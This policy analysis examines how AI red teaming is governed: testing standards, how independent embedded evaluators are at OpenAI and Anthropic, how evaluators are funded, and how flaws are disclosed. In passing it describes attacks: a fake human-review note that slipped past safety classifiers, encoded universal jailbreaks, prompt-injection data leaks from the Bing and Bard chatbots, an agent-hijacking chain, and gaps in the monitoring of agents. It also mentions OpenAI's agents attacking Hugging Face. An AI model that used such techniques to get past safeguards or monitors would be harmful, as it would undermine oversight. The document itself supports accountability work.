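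Buyers have a strong reason to want standards soon. A hospital that hires a red team usually cannot tell whether a report with two findings means the product is safe or the team is weak. It will therefore tend to choose on price, and careful testers will lose work to careless ones. According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, buyers had no independent way before August 2026 to check whether a security firm understood the AI systems it was testing.

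The case for waiting is that nobody knows which methods work best. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) observes that few resources for evaluating AI offer evidence that they are usable or effective in practice. If a standard required the wrong method, firms would lose time they could have used to look for real flaws. They might also train their staff to pass the assessment. An early list of required attacks could have left out instructions hidden in email, which mattered little until AI systems could read a user's inbox.

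NIST outlined an international standard for testing AI, which it planned to hand over to ISO and its partner organisation, the IEC. It decided not to prescribe particular methods or technical details, because both AI and the ways of testing it were changing so quickly. Instead, the standard would be a framework to help organisations design their own tests. This avoids locking in bad methods, but a hospital could not use such a general framework to choose between two red teams.

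Early standards also tend to favour whoever already has written procedures. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models and pointed NIST to its own reports as a record of current practice. One of those reports describes how Forum members use outside assessments "where appropriate" (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). Developers know a great deal about testing these models, but a standard based mainly on their practices might let them decide when outside testing is appropriate, which is one of the questions a public network is meant to settle.

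The case for waiting to set standards is strong for methods, and for certificates that depend on knowing the right method, but weak for records, reports and conduct. Red teaming doesn't need to be a mature science for it to be clear that testers should record the model version, or that a test environment meant to be closed should have no outside access. The 2026 cases also show that waiting harms people outside the industry.

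A network could therefore make its rules on reports and conduct compulsory from the start and treat its advice on methods as provisional. It could accept CREST accreditation as evidence of a firm's security skills, alongside work samples, without making accreditation a requirement.

CHECK has two ways to keep its standard current. NCSC plans a review every autumn, and it revised the standard a little over seven months after the first version. NCSC also tells testers to check web applications for the ten most serious risks listed by OWASP, a software security nonprofit, which can update its list without NCSC having to rewrite its rules. An AI network could do the same with a list of known attacks, as long as testers also had time for attacks not on it.

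A coordinating body could also test whether a standard for people or firms works. It could ask a developer to build 20 known flaws into a practice model, then give several accredited and unaccredited teams a week each to find them. If the accredited teams found 14 on average and the others found six, buyers would have a reason to pay for accredited teams. If the results were similar, the body could drop the requirement to avoid keeping out more good testers.

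## Can red teamers stay independent of the companies they test?

A skilled team that follows every professional rule can still give a misleading picture of a model if the developer controls the conditions of the test. Outside evaluators published serious criticism of AI companies in 2026, so some independence is possible. But the companies usually chose the evaluators and decided what they could see. A coordinating body could fairly easily take over choosing and paying the testers. Taking control of access and publication would be harder, because the developer holds the model and the records.

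### Four ways to influence a test

A developer can choose and pay the testers, limit their access and control what they publish. Any of these can distort the results, even if everyone acts in good faith.

Suppose a developer has doubts about how its AI agents behave but none about its model's biological risks. If it invites only a biosecurity group to test the model, the group may write an honest and reassuring report about pathogens, and few readers will notice that nobody tested the agents.

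Payment influences testers more slowly, because they want to be hired again. A firm might call a borderline flaw "moderate" instead of "serious" while discussing next year's contract with the developer. Developers can also compensate testers with services instead of money. METR says it refuses money from AI companies, but they give it substantial free use of their models for testing, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*.

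A tester's access limits which questions she can answer. With an ordinary customer account, she might discover that a model hides its mistakes, but she would need the training records to find out whether the developer had accidentally rewarded it for doing so.

A developer can influence the published result without changing its conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. A company could have made METR's argument look weak by withholding the most worrying fact.

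A developer can give up one kind of influence over red teamers and keep the other three, so readers learn little from the label "independent" on a report until they know about all four.

### The METR and Redwood pilot

METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents during a small pilot of embedded evaluation. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from each nonprofit could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff.

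OpenAI received a 61-page report. A broad public summary came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it. According to The Straits Times, the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions, although they could in some earlier evaluations.

In one of those earlier evaluations, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. They state on the first page that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Under the pilot's terms, the evaluators could not give readers that assurance on their own authority.

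OpenAI had some influence over the Hugging Face investigation too. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, says the company changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, although the researchers said their main conclusions stayed the same. Limited time also restricted the investigators' access. The three of them first had two days on site and ended up with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, and Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

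OpenAI says it has since patched all the flaws from the pilot that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood say they have not verified this. They examined the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's own claim that the current system is free of these flaws.

The evaluators had reasons to accept these terms. They said the pilot was never meant to give the public a full view of OpenAI's monitoring, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. Publishing 61 pages on how to evade a monitoring system would also have been reckless while any of the flaws remained open. But that only justifies withholding the technical details. OpenAI could have let the evaluators describe how much it had removed without putting anyone at risk.

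### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators employee-like access and the right to publish key findings without editorial control. Sam Altman soon made similar promises for OpenAI. Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic softened its position within days.

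Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic generally aims to share such details after an internal review if the stakes justify it. METR also keeps the team's work from METR researchers on other Anthropic projects.

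Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories the two sides agreed on in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text.

Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. The company is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will see less but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier will carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. The consultancy Accenture's work is also at an early stage, and its AI business, Faculty,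 is due to test models and assess whether they behave as intended.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
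- Strong tests and red teaming do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during OpenAI's internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can examine relevant code, training data and records of some training runs, and can query checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. But it can study only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because the information is unfavourable.

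The strictest terms cover Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an engineer who is not on the list tells an Apollo researcher over lunch that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. The researcher must involve OpenAI before discussing it in any depth. If OpenAI then refuses to confirm the story and the records Apollo can see don't settle it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it cannot tell readers about the alleged gap in monitoring. An engineer who knew these rules might well not mention the problem.

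OpenAI gave METR more latitude. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and will set its own priorities within that run. It also plans to test how well OpenAI's monitoring catches misbehaviour, but the two were still discussing the scope of that test in November. Transluce, another research lab, will examine whether the safety tests OpenAI runs after training are adequate. It plans to study in 2027 how the company uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

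Goodfire, by contrast, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is weak evidence that anyone is checking OpenAI.

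The table compares four of these arrangements. In all of them the developer agreed to the evaluator it would let in.

| Arrangement | Size of the job | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Two researchers for three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, with redactions the evaluators could not independently disclose |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Agreed models, periods and questions, and staff OpenAI selects | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact the evidence |
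| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, with three exceptions | No veto, and narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Limited to a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it |

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics found OpenAI's terms much weaker than Altman's promise in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message one another. The lack of access to Slack is serious because a new employee on a monitoring team would probably spend her first week reading old messages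 to find out what had gone wrong before she arrived.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company can set different terms for each assessor and has the final say over much of what they investigate. It also notes that OpenAI admitted in a footnote that the METR assessment will be less expansive than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that outside researchers should ideally have access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

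OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it has a process for giving them official statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the access is deep and covers the tools and models that matter most for the claims under assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also argues the access will help assessors find failures it had not anticipated. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

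The critics are right about the promise. A recruit who could talk only to selected colleagues would not be an employee in the ordinary sense. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the voluntary White House accord, and Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise.

The assessments still have value. Mowshowitz himself is glad they are happening and considers the assessors credible. Apollo's right to report a refused attestation is valuable because readers who see five refusals in one report will draw conclusions. METR's freedom within the largest training run could also be worth more than wide access to a minor one. The agreements are much better than the summer pilot in one respect, because they let Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

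### Is Anthropic's arrangement independent enough?

Anthropic's terms for METR are closer to employee-level access, but they have also drawn criticism. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has close ties to Anthropic and too few staff, and because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at will.

METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. METR would probably have to withdraw under similar rules. Because qualified evaluators are scarce, a network could apply such rules to individuals instead of whole organisations, for example by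 barring an evaluator from assessing a team run by her former housemate.

METR's record suggests that friendly relations with the companies it tests have not stopped it from criticising them. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR said it did not think the report adequately supported the conclusion that Anthropic's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic gave METR greater access five months later, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw the unredacted text and could comment on the redactions in the public version. However, one harsh review is limited evidence. Nobody outside the two organisations can tell whether METR would be equally blunt about a finding that could delay a profitable model.

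The complaint that the team is too small is harder to dismiss. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab. He says they would have access to as many documents as employees do and would spend most of their time keeping up. If Anthropic's staff produced 200 relevant documents a day, each member of the team would have to read about 33 of them before starting any tests. The evaluators can still do useful work if they choose a few questions and say what they did not cover.

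Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose its regulator or ask the examiners to leave. Gyges's strongest objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever the contract allows. Better publication terms would not resolve this, because an evaluator who has lost access has no new findings to publish.

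### Who pays the evaluators?

An evaluator that takes no money from developers has to find it elsewhere, usually from philanthropists or governments.

Philanthropy currently provides large sums. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). This money lets evaluators criticise a developer without losing a customer and can pay for work that no developer would commission.

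But donors can have stakes in AI companies too. Stan reports that the next wave of this funding depends on AI companies listing their shares on the stock market. If evaluators' findings lowered the price of those shares, their future donors might have less to give.

In September, the writer Kevin Bass alleged that money from Anthropic shares held by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, helps to fund the philanthropies that support METR. Protos reported the allegation without checking it. Moskovitz says his foundation holds all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit from them. Coefficient Giving's chief executive says the shares did not go to his organisation.

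Even if Bass has traced the money correctly, he has not shown that anyone changed a finding. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is also evidence against a simple trade of grants for praise. The concern about incentives is still reasonable. Evaluators could publish the name of every large donor, and donors could publish their holdings in AI companies. An evaluator could also cap each donor's share of its income at, say, 20%, so that it could survive losing one.

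More money will not quickly produce more evaluators. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organisation is struggling to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A new funder might hire people away from METR, so part of any budget should go on training new evaluators.

Public funding of evaluators predates the embedded pilots. By 2024 AISI had contracted Apollo Research to develop tests for deception. Apollo was also working with AI companies and had red-teamed an OpenAI service that lets customers adapt OpenAI's models. Public money therefore does not make an evaluator independent if the evaluator also works for developers. A government can require the evaluator to declare that other work, and can pay for tests no company wants.

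The cost would be modest by government standards. In the invented pathogen case, nine testers worked a total of 198 days. At $2,000 a day, their fees would come to about $400,000. Ten such cases a year would cost about $4 million in fees, less than 6% of what METR raised in six months. Staff, computing and secure premises would add a lot. Public funding also exposes testers to political pressure, but having several independent funders could reduce the harm if one withdrew.

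### A clearinghouse between auditors and developers

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposes a more ambitious plan, which would stop developers from both choosing and paying their testers. It objects that safety claims about AI still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. It calls on the US Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would oversee private AI auditors and stand between them and the developers.

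The clearinghouse would first accredit auditors. Firms would have to meet minimum standards to take part, so developers could no longer hire unqualified friends as auditors. Like other accreditation, this would be evidence of competence, but it would not remove an auditor's wish to please the client.

Developers that chose to join would pay fees to finance the system. The fees are also meant to help new auditing firms enter the market. A small firm that specialises in children's safety, for example, might struggle to survive while it waited for a developer to hire it.

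Finally, the clearinghouse would assign an accredited auditor to each audit. Suppose five developers each pay $4 million a year into a common fund, and each audit costs $500,000. Before running costs, the fund could pay for 40 audits a year. When a developer needed a test of a new model's cybersecurity, the clearinghouse might find six qualified firms, remove two with conflicts of interest and pick one of the other four at random. Because the choice is random, writing a harsh report would not hurt an auditor's chance of getting the next job.

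Financial auditing shows why that last step matters. Companies on the American stock market choose and pay their own auditors. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can punish them. Congress also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

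These reforms did not end poor auditing. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. That overstates the general failure rate, because the inspectors deliberately pick many audits they consider risky, but it shows that much bad work still happens despite accreditation and inspection. Companies also still choose and pay their auditors, so the clearinghouse would go further than financial auditing has.

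The best evidence for neutral assignment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the people who measured their emissions. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them fixed fees from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the effect of random assignment alone is unknown. A smokestack reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about whether an AI agent is trustworthy.

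The weakest part of the plan is that developers could choose whether to join. If a developer left after a harsh report, the fund in the example would lose a fifth of its income. The clearinghouse would therefore have its own reason to keep its members happy, and auditors could feel that pressure indirectly. The American accounting board avoids this problem because the law makes companies pay its fees. A voluntary clearinghouse would need another way to discourage developers from leaving, such as hospitals and banks refusing to buy models from non-members.

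The authors want private auditors to do the testing partly because they believe recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more vulnerable to partisan influence. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body. An administration that disliked an auditor could try to change the accreditation rules, and random assignment would not prevent that.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of assessment could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

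Neutral assignment does not solve the New York problem. A clearinghouse could send an impartial auditor to check whether a model refuses to help build a bomb, while the same model wrongly turned down disabled people's applications for benefits. The developer could cite the audit as proof that the model is safe. To prevent this, the clearinghouse would need to choose the questions as carefully as it chose the auditors, with advice from people the system affects.

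### Terms a network could set now

A public network can reduce a developer's influence without waiting for Congress to act. The coordinating body can choose testers from its own roster, pay them itself, and offer every developer the same contract instead of negotiating a new one each time.

For the invented pathogen model, the contract might give the developer 15 working days to request redactions in three categories: instructions that would help someone cause harm, customers' data, and trade secrets that are not needed to understand the risk. The testers would control the rest of the text. The published report would list how many passages the developer had removed in each category, and the testers could note where a removal weakened the evidence for a conclusion. The developer could publish a reply but not edit the report.

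The hard cases would be trade secrets that also bear on the risk. Suppose the model refuses questions about pathogens only because of one unusual training method, and the testers believe the method will fail when users write in code. The developer would want to keep the method secret, but the testers would want to explain their doubts. A technical referee whom both sides had accepted before the test could read the disputed passage in confidence and decide within a week. The referee might let the testers publish that the safeguard depends on a single method and that they expect it to fail against coded text, but not how the method works.

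The same contract could let testers speak privately to any employee who agreed to talk. In October, METR proposed private staff interviews to developers, along with timely publication and openness about limits on access. OpenAI's attestation rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be mistaken and testers should not report gossip as fact. A better rule would require testers to seek confirmation from a document or a second employee and to give the company a chance to respond, but would not let the company keep a confirmed account out of the report.

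A developer could refuse to sign. Without legal powers, the coordinating body could not force the developer to give it access, but it could still test the public product through ordinary customer accounts and publish which terms the developer had rejected.

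## How do findings lead to a response?

A contract that lets testers publish does not oblige anyone to fix the flaws they find. Somebody has to confirm that each flaw is real, judge how serious it is and tell everyone who can fix it. Computer security has a routine for this called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and publishes later on agreed terms. AI developers have copied parts of this routine, mostly for testers they already know.

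### From report to closure

In a public network, the coordinating body would triage each reported finding by checking it, judging its severity and deciding who must act. A red teamer outside a network usually reports straight to the developer, which then makes almost all the decisions in the table.

| Step | Who decides in a network | What commonly goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The coordinating body | The report omits the model version or settings, so the attack fails when someone else tries it |
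| Severity | The coordinating body, after hearing the developer | The developer argues for a lower rating, or nobody has agreed what the ratings mean |
| Notice to the developer | The coordinating body | The report lands in a general inbox and never reaches the right team |
| Notice to other developers | The coordinating body | A confidentiality agreement forbids it |
| Interim limits | The developer | A popular feature stays on while engineers work on the fix |
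| Fix | The developer | The fix blocks the exact prompt in the report but not the weakness behind it |
| Retest | The coordinating body, using the original testers if it can | Nobody has set aside money to bring them back |
| Publication | The testers and the coordinating body, on terms agreed before the test | Dangerous details come out too early, or nothing ever comes out |

Flaws are harder to reproduce in AI systems than in most software because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If an attack works one time in five, a triage team that gives up after five failed attempts will wrongly reject it about a third of the time.

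Red teamers and developers often disagree about how serious a flaw is. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe the experience of FAR.AI, a nonprofit led by Gleave that tests models for several developers before release. The developers listen to its reports, but they contest the severity of the flaws, set their own timetables and do not guarantee that they will act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rating criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. Anthropic has published a severity scale, written with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but it covers only jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards) used to get help with hacking.

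Interim limits are restrictions that reduce the danger until a fix is ready. If a tester shows that a stranger's email can make an assistant transfer money, the developer could switch off transfers that afternoon and spend two weeks on the repair. Developers lose customers when they do this, and a coordinating body without legal powers can only ask them to. The body could make the request easier by agreeing with developers beforehand which severity ratings call for a limit within a day.

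Some repairs will never be complete. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out that a small code change often fixes an ordinary software flaw, but many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. They suggest recording such a weakness as a class and each attack as a separate flaw within it. A developer could then mark one attack as fixed without claiming to have fixed the whole weakness. For many AI findings, "closed" will mean only that the attack has become slower, more expensive and easier to notice.

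This makes the retest more important, because a fix the developer reports could be anything from a new filter for one phrase to a redesign. For example, METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes that OpenAI reported after their 2026 pilot.

### The 2025 tests of OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2025, AISI and the American institute, then called CAISI, found flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems that the companies repaired. The main accounts are two company posts from 12 September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

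In May, AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and it continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. It also switched off selected protections so that the testers could attack one part at a time.

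Teams from AISI and OpenAI met roughly once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI routinely tested it again. AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI triaged more than a dozen detailed reports from AISI. Some led to product changes, some to changes in policy enforcement, and others to retraining the classifiers that detect dangerous content. One group of flaws came from OpenAI's configuration of the product and let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

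When CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent in July, its testers found two security flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

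If CAISI had stopped after its first assessment, both flaws would probably have been given low priority. Severity ratings should therefore be provisional, and whoever triages a new flaw should assess it alongside the older ones that are still open.

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for jailbreaks. The testers found that a false note saying a human had already reviewed the material could get it past the classifiers, and Anthropic patched this. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised a harmful conversation by encoding it. Anthropic decided that blocking this one attack would not be enough, so it redesigned the safeguard to deal with the whole class of attacks. The institutes also built a program that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it worked on many requests, and in September Anthropic was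 still using the result to strengthen its defences.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirm that the work took place, but they refer readers to the companies' posts for details and give no retest results. OpenAI reports AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. But OpenAI had switched off bans for AISI, so the tests could not show whether a ban would have come in time.

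The arrangement was also voluntary. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic later withheld its model Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release and let only selected US organisations use it. AISI may still find flaws after release, but Anthropic could most easily have changed the safeguards before then.

### Flaws that several developers share

When one company fixes a flaw, users of its competitors' products can remain exposed to it. In spring 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger told Microsoft that instructions hidden on a web page could make its Bing chatbot leak a user's conversation. The chatbot would display an image whose web address contained text from the conversation, and the user's browser would send that text to the attacker's server when it fetched the image. Microsoft fixed this in June. In September Google connected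 its Bard chatbot to users' emails and documents, and Rehberger and two other researchers soon found that a shared document could make Bard leak conversations in the same way. Google took about a month to fix it.

Rehberger had already described the Bing flaw publicly, so Google could have known about it. Even when other developers are told about a flaw, someone at each company therefore still has to check whether it affects the company's products, including those it has not launched yet.

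Red teamers are often not allowed to tell other companies about a flaw they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear risks cover every finding with a non-disclosure agreement, and that Anthropic's agreement still applies after the company has fixed the flaw. A tester who finds that the same trick works on two companies' models may not know whether she can warn the second. This gap is serious because many tricks carry over from one model to another, as they did in the 13-model competition.

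Developers can warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have agreed to share such information. Nobody outside the Forum knows how much members use it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask them to publish figures.

They also propose a third party to receive jailbreak reports year-round. It would rate each report on a common scale, notify every affected developer and the relevant government agencies at the same time, and set a deadline after which the finder could publish. The CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University, has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. A public network's coordinating body could do the same for its members' findings.

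Each extra recipient makes an attack more likely to leak before companies fix the flaw. The body could reduce this risk by testing a new attack on other companies' public products itself and sending the working prompts only to the companies whose products fail.

### Britain's principles for disclosure programmes

In 2025, AISI and NCSC published *From bugs to bypasses*, which advises developers that want outsiders to report ways around their safeguards. It covers safeguard bypass bounty programmes, which pay for reports, and safeguard bypass disclosure programmes, which accept reports but don't necessarily pay for them.

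The first principle is to have sound security management in place before inviting reports. As Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, explains, a developer without it might mishandle what it receives. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists three more:

- The programme should have a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success.
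- The developer should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before the programme opens.
- Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, with the help of unique reference numbers and tools for copying and sharing conversations.

Fixing obvious flaws before launching a programme saves a lot of work. Suppose a developer leaves one in place and 200 people report it. If each report takes an hour to check, one employee spends five weeks confirming a flaw the developer could have found in a day.

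The advice builds on NCSC's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit v2*, a guide for ordinary software. According to the toolkit, a disclosure policy should explain how to make contact securely, what to put in a report, what is in scope and what the finder can expect next. Telling finders what to expect takes little effort and would address a common complaint. In October 2025, for example, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

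AISI and NCSC warned that triage can be expensive and that a programme does not in itself make a model safer. They left open some of the hardest questions, including how to judge severity without knowing where people will use a model, and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models.

### Red teamers with no contract

A hobbyist or academic who tests a chatbot without permission may be breaking its terms of use. The developer could close her account or sue her, even if she reports everything she finds. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed that developers offer two kinds of safe harbour. The legal kind is a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure rules, and the technical kind is a promise not to suspend their accounts for that testing. The technical kind matters in practice because a researcher who loses her account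 halfway through a study cannot finish it.

The group turned to shared flaw reporting in 2025 and has since built a tool for it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI* that the main problem is that researchers often do not know where to send a report. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. One system's form had seven fields and another's had 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight passed information on to other organisations.

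Researchers wanted short forms, but the people receiving reports wanted enough detail to act on. FLARE-AI, a new reporting tool, requires only six answers, then asks follow-up questions based on them. A flaw in Claude, for example, might appear only in one version, with extended reasoning on, when someone uses it through another company's product. The tool then produces a machine-readable report that the researcher can download or send to several developers and public databases at once. FLARE-AI is still an early project, and developers decide for themselves whether to respond.

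Developers' own progress has been uneven. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026. Anthropic's most open programme covers jailbreaks that make its model Fable 5 help with hacking. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, warn other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The programme does not pay for reports. Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and prefers users to report bad answers within the product. But in-product feedback is a poor way to explain a method that works on hundreds of requests.

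HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for others, launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research in 2026. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reports that companies adopting it promise not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support researchers if somebody else takes such action. Companies can advertise their adoption of the safe harbour on their HackerOne pages.

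The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that it will not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal law against hacking. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, doubts that this protects all AI research. A prosecutor might not consider it security research to test whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women. The policy also does not stop private lawsuits, and a developer's promise not to sue cannot bind anyone else. If a tester makes an AI assistant open a stranger's mailbox, the stranger could still sue.

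Sexual images of children pose the most serious legal risk to testers. Where possession alone is a crime, a tester who saves such an image as evidence may be breaking the law, whatever her intentions. Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 reporting systems gave guidance on this. A network should tell members who encounter such images to stop testing at once, save nothing and use a reporting route that lawyers have approved.

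### The OpenAI dismissals

Employees can help outside evaluators find and understand the right records, but they may risk their jobs. In October 2026 three former OpenAI safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, publicly disputed the company's reasons for firing them. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR.

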